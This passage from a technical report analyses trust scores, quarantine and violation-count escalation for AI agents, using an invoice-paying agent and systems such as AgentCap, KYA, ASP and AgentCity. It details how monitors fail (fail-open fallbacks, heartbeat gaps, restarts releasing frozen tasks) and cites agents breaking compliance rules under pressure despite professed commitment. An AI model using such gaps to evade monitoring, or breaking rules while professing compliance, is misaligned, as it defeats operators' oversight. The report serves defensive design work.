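Averaged over a long period, the score stops changing when this expression equals t. Solving for t gives the long-run mean:

r(1 − p) / (r(1 − p) + dp).

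With the defaults, the mean is about 0.77 when 1% of outcomes are anomalous, 0.62 at 2% and 0.39 at 5%. It reaches the sandbox threshold of 0.3 at about 7%. (These figures, and those in the rest of this discussion of AgentCap's rule, are calculations from the published rule.)

An agent with 5% anomalies has odds of 19 to 1 in favor of a normal outcome. AgentCap's rule divides those odds by d/r, which is 30 with the defaults, leaving 0.63 to 1, or a score of 0.39. In the long run, AgentCap behaves like a beta reputation in which each bad outcome counts 30 times. An ordinary beta score for the same agent would settle near 0.95, so an operator who reads 0.39 as the chance that the agent will behave properly greatly underestimates that chance.

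The detector's false alarms count toward p along with its correct flags. The gate in the earlier table of 1,000 payments had a false-alarm rate of 4%. If those false alarms counted as anomalies, an agent that never did anything harmful would have an average trust score of 0.44. The sample policy's payment threshold is 0.8. An agent's average falls below that when more than one outcome in 121 counts as anomalous, so even a 1% false-alarm rate per action is too high for that policy.

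An individual agent can cross a threshold long before the mean does, because each anomaly lowers the score by a large step. At 5% anomalies, an agent at its mean of 0.39 needs one more anomaly to fall to 0.27 and into the sandbox. Even if the anomalies were evenly spaced, one every twenty outcomes, an agent starting at 0.8 would drop below 0.3 at the seventh anomaly, after 140 outcomes. Randomly timed anomalies sometimes come close together, and then the agent can reach the sandbox much sooner.

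### How a refusal leads to more refusals

The long-run mean assumes that the score has no effect on p. In AgentCap the score does affect p, because a low score is a reason for denial and the gate's denials count as anomalous outcomes. Counting denials this way is meant to make an agent lose trust while it probes for gaps in the policy, but it also means that a fall in trust can cause further falls.

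The sample banking policy requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money. Suppose the invoice agent is new, with a score of exactly 0.8, and a detector wrongly flags its first payment. The score falls to 0.56, so the gate refuses the next payment, and that refusal lowers the score to 0.392. When the agent tries again, a second refusal lowers the score to 0.274 and puts the agent in the sandbox. AgentCap's policy and update rule imply that one false alarm can send a harmless agent to the sandbox this way, but its developers did not test the sequence.

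This can happen even if the agent never retries a denied payment. AgentCap returns the reason for each denial, so a sensible agent might not retry, but if two more invoices are waiting, trying to pay them has the same effect. The sample policy also requires a balance check before each payment, but counting those checks as normal outcomes raises the final score only from 0.274 to 0.281. Refusals of harmless calls are not rare in practice, since agents that were not under attack completed 3 to 12 percentage points fewer benchmark tasks with AgentCap than without it.

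A good record doesn't prevent the first refusal either. The score cannot exceed 1, so any anomaly leaves it at 0.7 or lower, and the agent can't pay anyone until the score recovers. If a new agent stops proposing payments after one false alarm, it needs 79 normal outcomes in a row to climb from 0.56 back to 0.8. With a 1% false-alarm rate, it has about a 45% chance of doing so without another flag. An agent whose score was nearly perfect before the false alarm needs 41 normal outcomes in a row.

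An agent that keeps proposing payments at its usual rate may never recover. Each proposal now counts as an anomaly, so p is at least the share of its calls that are payments. When that share is 10%, the long-run mean is 0.23, which is below the sandbox threshold, even if the agent does nothing else wrong.

### Remedies and their prices

The most direct fix is to stop counting refusals that happen only because trust is low. AgentCap already records the exact reason for each denial, so it could ignore these refusals and still penalise an agent for, say, using an account number from an untrusted document. After one false alarm, the invoice agent's score would then stay at 0.56 however many payments it proposed. However, a hijacked agent could also keep trying to pay without losing more trust. The gate would refuse every attempt, but the agent would keep the capabilities that require less trust,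 such as reading files, and repeated attempts would no longer put it in the sandbox.

*KYA* (2026), an open-source toolkit for governing agents, breaks the loop more completely. Its gates report misbehaviour to a separate score but do not use that score when deciding on a call, so that past misbehaviour cannot block later legitimate actions. The drawback is that the gates treat an agent's next call the same way whether its record is terrible or spotless, so someone reading the score has to intervene.

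KYA also keeps a trust score from 0 to 100, with penalties that depend on the type of event. A refusal lowers the score by 2 points, a call to a tool outside the agent's list by 3, a data leak by 10, and an attempt to reach another customer's data by 15. An agent starts at 50 and is classed as "blocked" below 15. If it regains no points along the way, it reaches that category after 18 refusals or four data leaks (the first figure is calculated from the published penalties). The weights keep minor events from shutting an agent down quickly, but someone has to choose them, and KYA's defaults are based partly on expert judgement.

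Another approach is to penalize a fault only once, even if it causes several symptoms. In *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks*, Sharma, Uttam and Kumar (2026) present a proposal from Ericsson for scoring the tools that agents use to manage mobile networks. Their formula has a provision for counting only the largest of the penalties that share a cause. In their example, a faulty update makes a tool lose 18 points for drifting recommendations, 10 for worse network performance and 3 for an anomaly. The score drops from 100 to 69, just below the limit of 70 that triggers closer monitoring. If the provision applied to all three penalties, the score would be 82 (calculated from their formula).

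As written, that provision would not help the invoice agent, because it groups penalties by the action that triggered them, and every new payment proposal is a new action. A gate could use a broader rule that treats refusals caused by an earlier false alarm as part of that alarm. But it is hard to decide which refusals share a cause, and a rule that groups too many together will count several real violations as one.

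Separate scores for different capabilities also limit the damage from a false alarm. If payments and email are scored separately, a false alarm about an email would not stop the agent from paying suppliers. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) combines the two ideas by making an agent reach both an overall threshold for each capability and a threshold on each specific kind of check that the capability requires.

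Separate scores also help when an agent builds its record on easy tasks. In AgentCap, the 79 normal outcomes that restore an agent's right to pay could all be balance checks, which reveal little about whether it pays the right people. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks, and suggests replacing the single score with a set of credentials, each for a particular context. Jøsang and Ismail's weights offer a simpler solution, since a payment could count for more than a balance check.

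Separate scores leave less evidence for each score. An agent that makes 10,000 reads and 40 payments a month has plenty of data for its reading score and very little for its payment score. Separate scores also delay warnings. If planted text in the agent's memory causes trouble with emails first, a payment score that ignores emails will remain high until a payment goes wrong. Adding an overall threshold reduces this risk, but it partly brings back the problem that separate scores were meant to solve.

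Faster recovery is the easiest change. With r = 0.05, the highest value in AgentCap's sweep, the agent would need 16 normal outcomes instead of 79 to return from 0.56 to 0.8. But the long-run mean trust score for an agent with 5% anomalies would rise from 0.39 to 0.76, and the mean would fall to 0.3 only if 28% of outcomes were anomalous. An agent could misbehave in one action out of four and still, on average, stay out of the sandbox. Faster recovery also would not help an agent that proposes three payments in a row, because it has no normal outcomes between them.

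In KYA, scores recover over time, which creates a different bias, against busier agents. With a 1% false-alarm rate, an agent making 1,000 calls a day gets ten false alarms a day, while one making 100 calls gets one. If both recover at the same daily rate, the busier agent ends up with a lower score although the two are equally reliable. AgentCap avoids this by tying recovery to outcomes.

*Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) prefers a few named states, such as normal, restricted and quarantined, to what it calls "opaque trust scores", because operators can understand and audit the states. The criticism is fair, since a score of 0.392 could result from two recent anomalies or from a long mixed history. But named states would not remove the feedback loop. AOS lists repeated policy denials among the events that should move an agent to a stricter state, so if the restrictions themselves cause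 denials, a harmless agent can still be moved to stricter and stricter states.

### What score a new agent should get

Jøsang and Ismail assumed that no trader could change identity and left the problem of newcomers open. The survey *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (2025) reports that later systems usually give newcomers an arbitrary or neutral starting score. It adds that a neutral score rewards anyone with a bad record for abandoning it and registering again.

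AgentCap's starting score of 0.8 is generous. A new agent meets the sample policy's payment threshold on its first day, while an established agent with 1% anomalies averages below that threshold. Starting at 0.5, as in the beta system, would require 92 normal outcomes before the first payment, and two anomalies would be enough to sandbox the agent. Neither starting score solves the problem, because a single score does not show how much evidence it is based on.

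*Tempting the Agent* (2026), an economic model of markets for AI agents, separates the level of a reputation from its maturity, the depth of the track record behind it. A new identity starts with little of either. The beta system's two counts already contain both, so a gate could require, for example, a score of 0.8 based on at least 50 outcomes. *SGTO-MAS* (2026) corrects its trust score for the number of interactions so that newcomers don't appear more trustworthy than their short history justifies.

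Sharma and colleagues keep a tool's trust score separate from its permissions. A new tool starts with the maximum score of 100, but in a "Learning" state, in which the network operator learns its normal behaviour and watches it more closely. It becomes "Trusted" only after a minimum period with few enough anomalies. For the invoice agent, a similar arrangement might send every payment in the first month to a clerk regardless of the score. The company would pay for those phone calls, but it would also learn how often the detector flags harmless payments before the agent starts losing authority because of false alarms.

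In an open market, where anyone can register agents, a waiting period does not stop people from registering many of them. *AgentValve* (2026) requires a new seller of services to pay a non-refundable fee for its initial trust, so each additional identity costs money. A company running its own agents doesn't need a fee, but it does need to assign the identities itself and make sure that restarting or renaming an agent does not reset its score to the starting value of 0.8.

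Importing a reputation from elsewhere would shorten the wait, but current public records are unreliable. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined a registry for AI agents on three blockchains and found that most registered identities were placeholders. A single feedback record, costing between $0.0027 and $0.055, was enough to fabricate a reputation.

### Whether the record should survive a change of model or prompt

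An agent can keep its name and credentials while the model behind it changes completely. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) points out that classical reputation systems assume fairly stable identities and were not designed for participants whose code is replaced.

Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, measured how much such a change matters. They gave three open-weight models the same persona (a description of a compliance-minded assistant) and the same short memory of resisting pressure to cut corners. The models then chose between compliant and non-compliant options in 12 regulated fields, and in most scenarios someone pressed them to break the rules. A separate language model judged their choices across 5,760 runs.

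With the persona and memory, Gemma4-31B complied in 97.1% of runs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 94.5% and GLM-5.3-Flash in 93.8%. Switching between Gemma and GLM therefore changed compliance by 3.3 percentage points, and switching between Gemma and DeepSeek changed it by 2.5. The 0.7-point difference between GLM and DeepSeek was not statistically significant. Repeating the runs with the same model changed compliance by at most 0.8 points. The result for Gemma and DeepSeek is fragile because its confidence interval begins at 0.1 points and Kang and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons.

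A difference of a few points in compliance can change a trust score a lot. If AgentCap counted each non-compliant choice as an anomaly, the long-run mean score would be 0.53 with Gemma and 0.34 with GLM. Scores in everyday work would probably be higher, because these scenarios are much harder. Even so, a gate could make the wrong decision if it relied on a score earned with one model after the agent had switched to another.

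The effects of changing the text around the model are just as hard to predict. The persona and memory raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points and had no significant effect on the other two models. Asking the model about its intentions doesn't help, because all three expressed strong commitment to the rules in every run, including those in which they later broke them. Kang and colleagues recommend testing the agent's actions under pressure before switching models.

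*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) has the strictest rule on old evidence: when the model behind an agent changes, all prior evidence expires and the agent must pass validation again. KYA detects such changes by computing a hash over 18 fields of the agent's definition, including its prompt, model and tools. It sends even a one-character change in any of these fields to an operator for review.

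Discarding the record at every change would be a problem for a company that edits its prompts weekly, because its agents would never have more than about a week of history. It could also benefit a bad agent. In AgentCap, resetting the score to 0.8 after a prompt edit would restore the payment rights of an agent that had fallen to 0.4. Setting the score to 0.8 or its old value, whichever is lower, would avoid that. But if a faulty prompt had caused the low score, the agent would stay restricted after the prompt was fixed until somebody cleared the agent.

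A more moderate solution in the beta system is to shrink both counts when something changes. Dividing 799 good outcomes and 199 bad ones by ten leaves the score at about 0.8, but new evidence then moves it roughly ten times as fast. The reduction could be small for a corrected typo and large for a new model.

None of this helps if nobody notices the change, as can happen when a provider alters a model's behaviour without changing its name. KYA's hash then stays the same, so the score can adjust only through new outcomes. AgentCap's score adjusts quickly. If 6.2% of outcomes are anomalies, the rate at which GLM broke the rules, half the gap between the old score and the new long-run mean closes after about 25 outcomes. A beta score based on 1,000 outcomes, with no forgetting factor, needs about 1,000 more to do the same.

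## What quarantine does and how it ends

Quarantine can hold a single action or restrict the whole agent. When the gate held the paper supplier's invoice, one payment waited for a clerk's phone call while the agent went on to the next invoice. When *AgentCap* sandboxes an agent, the agent loses every capability it had. These two forms of quarantine leave different amounts of damage to repair.

### Four kinds of quarantine

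| Measure | What stops | What continues | Work at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding one call | The flagged payment | The agent and its other calls | Little, unless the invoice falls due |
| Suspending a session | Every step of the current task | The agent's other sessions | Anything since the last saved state |
| Withdrawing some permissions | Payments, for example | Reading invoices and preparing payments | Tasks that need the lost permission |
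| Isolating the agent with its credentials | Everything the agent does under its identity | Other agents, if they can manage without it | All its open tasks |

*Attestation is All You Need* (2026), a security design for agents on supercomputers, bases its response on the severity of the violation. The system limits the agent's processor time and memory after a minor violation, and cuts off its access to shared files after a moderate one. It suspends the agent's job after a severe violation, and ends the job and revokes the agent's credentials after a critical one.

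When the gate holds a single call, its log already contains most of the evidence. Suspending a session can preserve much more. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes an economy of agents governed by rules on a blockchain. When the monitor freezes an agent, it saves the agent's full context, tool calls, messages and partial output, and stores a hash of that record on the blockchain. An agent that loses only some permissions keeps running and may overwrite its own memory, so investigators need a copy from the moment of the restriction.

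Isolation has to cover the agent's credentials as well as its process. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* warns that if an operator only stops the process, somebody can restart the agent with the same identity and permissions. It recommends first copying the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations, then attaching a deny-all policy to its role, and finally notifying the workflows that depend on it. This order protects the evidence, but the agent can still act during the copying. A payment gate could prevent that by holding all the agent's calls before the copying starts.

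Isolation is also easier when agents don't share credentials, because revoking a shared token stops every agent that uses it. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), which draws lessons from security incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, recommends separate credentials for every run because nobody can reliably trace an action to one agent if several hold the same administrative token.

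### From alert to decision

Gosmar, Coin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)*, propose a common format for reporting what state an agent is in. Their October 2026 draft is untested, but it usefully separates the alert from the decision. For the invoice agent, the sequence would be:

1. A sentinel, an agent that watches other agents' messages, suspects prompt injection. It changes the invoice agent's state from "normal" to "under-review" and gives a short reason, without copying the suspicious text.
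2. A coordinator, which acts for the human operator, compares the alert with those of other sentinels and with the agent's health and current tasks. It may also question the agent.
3. The coordinator sets the state to "quarantined", to "sandboxed" (reduced permissions), or back to "normal" if it finds no support for the alert.
4. Every subscribed component receives the new state at once, and the programs that distribute work stop sending tasks to a quarantined agent.

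The agent can't clear a state that a sentinel or the coordinator has set. The coordinator can overrule a sentinel, but not the other way around. The server keeps a history of who set each state.

The alert already suspends the agent, since that is what "under-review" means. Gosmar and colleagues set no time limit on that state, so a coordinator that never decides can leave a harmless agent suspended indefinitely. The protocol only reports states, and other components have to enforce them. It lets the operator revoke a quarantined agent's credential for sending status reports, but somebody must disable the agent's bank login separately.

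Ruan and Zhang describe four ways for a freeze to end. If the reviewer finds a false alarm, the frozen step runs again from the beginning, with no penalty. If the instructions were unclear, the reviewer can amend them and let the agent resume, but the agent loses 20 points on a reputation scale of 0 to 1,000. The reviewer can also have the task reassigned or end the whole mission, and in both cases the agent loses reputation and part of its financial deposit.

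### The telecom proposal's day of grace

The Ericsson proposal for mobile networks moves tools between trust states more slowly. Sharma and colleagues use these default rules:

| Change of state | Trust score | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted to Monitored | below 70 | an anomaly, no waiting period |
| Monitored to Restricted | below 50 | repeated anomalies or a policy breach, after at least 24 hours in Monitored |
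| Restricted to Revoked | below 20 | continued violations or an operator's decision, after at least 4 hours in Restricted |
| Monitored to Trusted | 80 or more | 14 days without an anomaly |
| Restricted to Monitored | 70 or more | operator approval |
| Revoked to Restricted | no set score | operator approval and a remedy for the cause |

A monitored tool keeps all its powers but is watched more closely. A restricted tool can only read, and a revoked tool can do nothing. A tool falls at 70 but returns only at 80, so that one with a score near 70 doesn't keep switching back and forth.

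The 24-hour grace period gives short disturbances time to pass and operators time to investigate. For example, if planned maintenance briefly worsens network performance, the tool's score can recover before the restriction takes effect, so the false alarm doesn't interrupt anyone's work.

However, a tool that has suddenly become dangerous gets the same 24 hours before it is restricted. Even if its score falls from 80 to 0 in one step, it moves only to the next state, Monitored. At two calls a minute, the rate in Sharma and colleagues' simulation, other agents could call it 2,880 times in that period (calculated from the published figures). Revocation takes at least 28 hours. Under the published rules, even an operator who decides to revoke a tool must wait 4 hours, although changing the policy's thresholds overrides the waiting periods. A critical violation leads straight to revocation only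 if the tool is still in its initial learning period.

The simulation understates this risk because it counts exposure only until other vendors' systems receive a warning, which takes a modelled average of 55 milliseconds. This assumes they stop using the tool as soon as they are warned, which the Monitored state does not require.

False restrictions can also last longer than Sharma and colleagues suggest. They call such restrictions "self-correcting" because a tool resumes full operation after its next clean evaluation, but their transition table requires an operator to approve the return.

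A grace period makes more sense when operators can undo the harm. In one worked example, the telecom system looks back 72 hours and finds 847 configuration changes by a faulty tool, which operators can then review and roll back. A company often can't recall a bank transfer, but the invoice agent could still have a grace period if the gate held its payments during that time and let it keep reading and preparing invoices.

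### A payment frozen halfway

Suppose the agent pays each invoice in three steps: it records the payment as pending, sends the transfer, and marks the invoice as paid. At 17:10 on a Friday, a sentinel suspends the agent after the bank has accepted the paper supplier's 4,200 euros but before the agent has marked the invoice. (The details are invented.)

If the alert was false and the gate follows AgentCity's rule, the step runs again from the beginning. If the three actions form one step, the supplier then gets 4,200 euros twice. The company can prevent this by giving every payment a unique reference that the bank uses to reject duplicates, or by checking the payment's status with the bank before releasing the agent.

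Another option is a containment level from *MI9* (2025), a framework for governing agents at runtime, that lets an agent finish its current task but not plan new work until a person reviews it. The invoice would then be marked as paid. But if the alert had come a minute earlier and the transfer itself was fraudulent, letting the task finish would be the wrong choice. The gate should therefore stop the agent before money leaves, but let it finish the bookkeeping once the bank has accepted a transfer.

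**No reviewer answers.** The clerk returns on Monday at nine, almost 64 hours later, and two other held invoices fall due on Saturday. The gate needs a rule for calls that aren't reviewed in time. Releasing them automatically would let a fraudster get payments through by submitting them on a weekend. Refusing them would cost the company late fees. With the costs in the earlier example, the cheapest rule without a reviewer is to refuse any payment with more than about a 0.005 probability of being harmful. For outputs that need human approval, Ruan and Zhang send an unanswered request to a backup group of reviewers, and the step fails if that group doesn't answer either.

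**The monitor fails.** If the sentinel crashes on Saturday, the gate can refuse every call from the agents it watched (failing closed) or allow every call (failing open). Failing closed lets a software fault, or anyone able to crash the sentinel, halt the company's agents, while failing open leaves them unsupervised. RATION partly fails open, since it falls back to its loosest policy when its Provisioner fails. Gosmar and colleagues choose a middle course, in which the coordinator sandboxes the affected agents until monitoring resumes. The invoice agent might then prepare payments without sending them.

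In ASP, the server detects failures through regular signals, called heartbeats, from each component. It declares a component unreachable after 2.5 intervals without a heartbeat. Since an interval can last from one second to five minutes, a crashed sentinel could go unnoticed for up to 12.5 minutes (calculated from the published limits).

Restarting a monitor can also release agents by accident. In AgentCity, a local component keeps the list of frozen tasks in memory, so a crash erases it. Ruan and Zhang require the component to reload the list from the blockchain before it routes any work, so that frozen tasks don't resume.

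**Other agents may depend on a quarantined agent.** A purchasing agent, for example, may be waiting for confirmation of a payment before it orders more paper. AWS recommends circuit breakers, which detect that an agent is unavailable and switch the workflow to a safe fallback, such as asking a person to place the order. If the invoice agent has started a subagent with its own access to the bank, the subagent needs to be isolated too, or it can keep making payments.

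Sharma and colleagues also reduce trust in tools that depend on a faulty one. Direct dependents lose half as many points as the faulty tool, the next layer loses a quarter as many, and the penalties stop after three layers. In 200 simulated runs, this procedure caught 91.7% of the affected tools, but nearly a third of the tools it restricted were unaffected.

Quarantining an agent does not remove what it has already written. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested what happens when an agent retrieves a permissive policy that has been revoked. In 62 runs, the agent chose an unsafe action and recorded its decision in a journal. A second agent, asked an ordinary operational question, repeated the decision in 42 of those runs. Filtering what the second agent read reduced this to 13. The experiment did not quarantine any agents, but an invoice agent's notes could spread a fraudulent account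 number in the same way.

So on Monday the clerk has to check the bank's records and the agent's notes as well as the original alert. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that a record of successful containment does not show that anyone repaired the affected data, or that the fault won't return once the agent resumes. The right conditions for release also depend on the case. In *Beyond Zero* (2026), a design for company security, passing an identity challenge ends some restrictions, but only the security team can lift others. AWS recommends that several people approve a quarantined agent's return. If the clerk finds planted instructions in the invoice agent's memory, the company should retire that copy and start a clean one with new credentials.

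### Quarantine as a way to deny service

Anyone who can make a harmless agent look suspicious can stop its work. An outsider who sends strange invoices, a compromised sentinel, or a competitor could all do this. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that vendors have an incentive to exaggerate faults in their rivals' tools and play down faults in their own. Their system keeps evidence for later audits but can't detect this manipulation as it happens.

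One safeguard is to limit who can trigger a quarantine. In ASP, a sentinel needs a credential that specifically authorises it to quarantine other agents. Ordinary agents can report that another agent keeps timing out, but the server only displays their reports next to that agent's own reports. Another safeguard is to penalise false reports. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), a new agent has a reputation of 2/3, which is just enough for its report to trigger a check. One false report lowers its reputation to 1/2, which is too low. The penalty doesn't help when the outsider's strange invoice sets off an automatic detector, because no agent has made a report to penalise.

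AgentCity's monitor freezes an agent if its output departs too far from its usual pattern, or if it makes more than 40 tool calls or sends more than 120 messages in a task. By default, three freezes of one agent within 20 minutes trigger an emergency stop of the whole mission. Ruan and Zhang recognise that someone could stop any mission by deliberately provoking three plausible anomalies.

One proposal is to raise the number of times an agent must be frozen before the mission stops as that agent's reputation rises. The threshold is three freezes for an agent with no reputation, four for a score of 500, five for 900, and six for the maximum of 1,000. This makes it harder to use an established agent to stop a mission. But since any one agent can trigger the stop, a mission with nine established agents and one newcomer can still be shut down by freezing the newcomer three times. A hijacked agent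 with an excellent record also gets more chances to do harm. The reputation scores may also be unreliable. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that no deployed reputation system both prevents agents from escaping a bad record under a new identity and corrects for biased praise.

Ruan and Zhang also propose doubling the counting window after each emergency stop, from 20 minutes to 40 and then 80. They intend this to prevent rapid cycles of stops, but it makes further stops more likely because a longer window gives freezes more time to accumulate. If false alarms freeze a new agent once an hour on average, at random times, the chance of at least three freezes in a given window is 0.5% for 20 minutes, 3% for 40 and 15% for 80 (calculated from the published rule).

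The earlier freezes also stay in the count unless reviewers mark them as false alarms. If reviewers clear the first stop within 15 minutes but don't mark the freezes as false alarms, all three are still inside the new 40-minute window, and another freeze soon afterwards halts the mission again. Ruan and Zhang have not yet tested either proposal.

A minimum interval between emergency stops would prevent stops in quick succession, but it would also delay the response to a real attack that followed a false alarm. It may be better to make the first response less drastic. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes circuit breakers that start with local measures, such as limiting how often particular agents can make requests, and pause the whole system only at the highest level. If AgentCity did the same, three false alarms could slow or isolate one agent while the rest of the mission continued.

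## Escalation by the number and the rate of violations

Many gates count violations, as AgentCity's emergency stop counts freezes, and move an agent to a stricter state after enough of them. A violation is any event that the gate counts against the agent, such as a denied call or a detector's alert. One denied payment may be a mistake by the agent or the gate, but ten denials in an hour suggest a problem that will also affect the next call. But harmless agents also accumulate violations through false alarms, and busy agents accumulate them faster.

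### Four ways to count

Let xᵢ be 1 if the gate records a violation on action i, and 0 otherwise. After n actions, a gate can use any of these measures:

- A lifetime count adds up all violations so far, x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ.
- A sliding window adds up only the violations among the last w actions, or in the last w minutes.
- A ratio divides the number of violations by the number of actions.
- A decaying count, C, lets old violations fade. Each action changes it to λC + xᵢ, where λ is slightly less than 1.

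Suppose the invoice agent takes 200 actions a session and never does anything harmful, but the gate wrongly records a violation on 0.5% of its actions. That is an average of one false alarm per session. The table shows how often each rule would stop this agent at that false-alarm rate and at 1%. The figures are calculated by treating false alarms as independent.

| Rule and limit | Harmless sessions stopped at 0.5% | At 1% |
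|---|---|---|
| 3 violations in a session | 8% | 32% |
| 20 violations in a lifetime | every agent, after about 20 sessions | every agent, after about 10 sessions |
| 3 violations within 50 actions | 2% | 10% |
| Ratio above 2%, checked after every action | 25% | 48% |
| Decaying count of 2, halving every 50 actions | under 8% | under 32% |

If a harmless agent averages one false alarm per session, a limit of three violations stops 8% of its sessions. Doubling the false-alarm rate quadruples that share to about 32%. A limit of five would stop 0.4% of harmless sessions at the lower rate and 5% at the higher one.

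A lifetime limit on violations eventually stops every agent, because false alarms add up. At a 0.5% false-alarm rate, an agent reaches a limit of 20 violations after about 4,000 actions, or four days if it runs five sessions a day of about 200 actions each. The count then mostly measures how much work the agent has done. Resetting the count at intervals solves this problem, but the limit has to suit the length of the interval.

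A sliding window counts only recent violations. The limit of three violations within 50 actions stops few harmless sessions because three false alarms rarely fall so close together. However, it misses an agent that steadily commits a violation every 30 actions, because no window contains more than two, even though the agent's violation rate is more than six times the normal one.

Ratios are comparable between busy and idle agents, but they are unstable early in a session, when one violation in ten actions gives a ratio of 10%. With a limit of 2%, a single false alarm anywhere in the first 49 actions stops the agent, and this happens in 22% of harmless sessions. Checking the ratio only at the end of the session would stop 0.4% of them. A compromise is to start checking at the hundredth action, which stops about 4% but leaves the first 99 actions without a limit. In long sessions, harmless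 actions dilute harmful ones, so after 10,000 balance checks an agent can commit about 200 violations before it exceeds a 2% limit.

The decaying count avoids the unstable start because it begins at zero and two violations can't quite bring it to the limit of 2. It also responds to steady violations. With one violation every 200 actions, the count peaks at 1.07. With one every 50 actions it approaches 2, and with more frequent violations it passes 2. The limit therefore corresponds roughly to a sustained violation rate of 2%. However, the count is harder to explain to an operator than "three violations in the last 50 actions".

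Retries break the assumption that false alarms are independent. If the agent retries each wrongly refused call twice and the gate refuses it both times, one false alarm becomes three violations. The limit of three then stops 63% of harmless sessions instead of 8%. Counting repeated refusals of the same call as one violation would prevent this, but it would hide how often a hijacked agent retries a refused call.

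### Published limits and batch work

Three published systems combine these rules in different ways. Microsoft's *Tutorial 17 — Advanced Trust & Behavior Monitoring* documents the behaviour monitor in the company's Agent Governance Toolkit. *ClawSentry* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a security gateway for coding agents. Rivaro's *Actor Governance* documents a product that controls both agents and human users. The table lists their default settings.

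| System | What it counts | Limit | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | calls | more than 100 in 60 seconds | quarantine |
| Microsoft | failed calls in a row | 20 | quarantine |
| Microsoft | attempts to use a forbidden capability, in total | 10 | quarantine |
| Wang and colleagues | calls to one tool | 10 in 5 seconds, or 20 in 60 seconds | higher session risk |
| Wang and colleagues | all calls | 60 in 60 seconds | higher session risk |
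| Rivaro | violations since the last release | 20 | quarantine |
| Rivaro | violations since the last release | 50 | termination |

Limits on the rate of violations penalise fast work. Suppose a rule stops an agent after three violations in ten minutes. If the invoice agent spreads its 200 actions over an hour, false alarms at the 0.5% rate will stop about 1% of its sessions. Doing the same work as a batch in less than ten minutes is no more dangerous, but the false alarms fall closer together and will stop 8% of sessions.

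A limit on calls, such as the 100 a minute in Microsoft's toolkit, can stop a batch job even if there are no violations. The toolkit releases a quarantined agent automatically after 15 minutes. It would quarantine an agent making 1,000 calls at 200 a minute nine times, for a total of two and a quarter hours (calculated from the published settings). If the toolkit instead slowed the agent to 100 calls a minute, the job would take ten minutes. Rivaro throttles high-risk agents in this way, to between 10 and 20 requests a minute, before resorting to quarantine.

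Microsoft's limit on consecutive failures catches persistent faults. If the bank's interface is down, every call fails and the agent reaches the limit after 20 calls. But any success resets the counter, so an agent whose calls fail at random half the time would make about two million calls on average before the monitor quarantined it. Successful calls don't reset the count of denials for forbidden capabilities. If the toolkit wrongly denied 0.5% of an agent's calls, the agent would reach the limit of ten denials after about 2,000 calls. If the count also carried over after the agent's release from quarantine, the next denial would quarantine it again.

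In ClawSentry, a burst of calls raises one of six risk dimensions, but doesn't block anything by itself. The gateway combines this dimension with others, such as the danger of the command and the sensitivity of the target. In the strictest published preset, ten calls to one tool in five seconds add 0.5 to the score, which is exactly the threshold for medium risk. High risk begins at 1.2. A batch job therefore attracts attention but keeps running unless there are other warning signs. Wang and colleagues report that the whole gateway greatly reduced successful attacks on two benchmarks, but they did not measure how much the frequency rules contributed.

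Rivaro's limit of 20 violations can quarantine an agent that has a high trust score. Each clean interaction adds 0.2 to the score and each violation subtracts 1. After 4,000 actions with a 0.5% false-alarm rate, an agent would have gained 796 points and lost 20, so its score would be at or near its ceiling when it reached the limit (calculated from the published settings). An administrator has to release the agent, and the count then restarts from zero.

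Quarantine can also come earlier, because Rivaro computes a risk score that includes the violation count. Each violation adds 2 points, and the total is multiplied by 1.5 if there has been a violation in the last 24 hours. With such a recent violation, a medium-severity alert, nine counted violations and a trust score of 80 give (30 + 18 + 6) × 1.5 = 81, just above the critical threshold of 80.

### How Agent Control Protocol combines points and counts

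*Agent Control Protocol*, a draft specification by a single author, builds its counts into the risk score of each request. The score is

RS = min(100, B + F_res + F_ctx + F_hist + F_anom).

| Term | Published points |
|---|---|
| B, type of action | read 0, payment 35 |
| F_res, resource | public 0, sensitive 15, restricted 45 |
| F_ctx, context | address outside the company network 20, outside working hours 15 |
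| F_hist, agent's history over 24 hours | recent denial 20, unusual frequency 15 |
| F_anom, running counts | more than 10 requests in 60 seconds 20; at least 3 denials in 24 hours 15; same kind of request at least 3 times in 5 minutes 15 |

The standard thresholds are 40 points for review and 70 for denial. Between them, the protocol's verdict is "escalated", which is the same as quarantining the call.

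Under a separate rule, three denials within ten minutes trigger a cooldown, during which the gate refuses everything the agent requests. The cooldown has a fixed length, five minutes by default. Approved requests between denials do not reduce the count.

The base score for a payment is five points below the threshold for human review, so almost any warning sign will trigger a review. Payments involving a sensitive resource start with a score of 50 and always need review. Suppose the invoice agent tries to pay 30 suppliers in one minute from a company account classed as sensitive. The gate would hold the first 11 payments for review, deny the next three because of the request rate, and block the other 16 during the cooldown (calculated from the published rules).

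A new agent would be denied sooner, because its lack of history adds five points to its score. In one test, such an agent made ten identical requests with a starting score of 55. The gate held the first three. The rule on repeated requests raised the fourth request's score to 70, so the gate denied it and the next two, and the cooldown blocked the last four. The extra five points thus move the first denial from the twelfth request to the fourth.

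The specification advises operators to set the limit on repeated requests according to the largest burst they expect from legitimate agents. For the invoice agent, operators would count its payments on the busiest day of the month before choosing a limit.

### Five hundred valid requests

The protocol's main experiment compares the gate with and without running counts. A single agent makes 500 identical transfer requests involving a public resource. Each request scores 35 on its own.

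| Verdict | Without counts | With counts |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 500 | 2 |
| Held for review | 0 | 8 |
| Denied | 0 | 3 |
| Blocked during cooldown | 0 | 487 |

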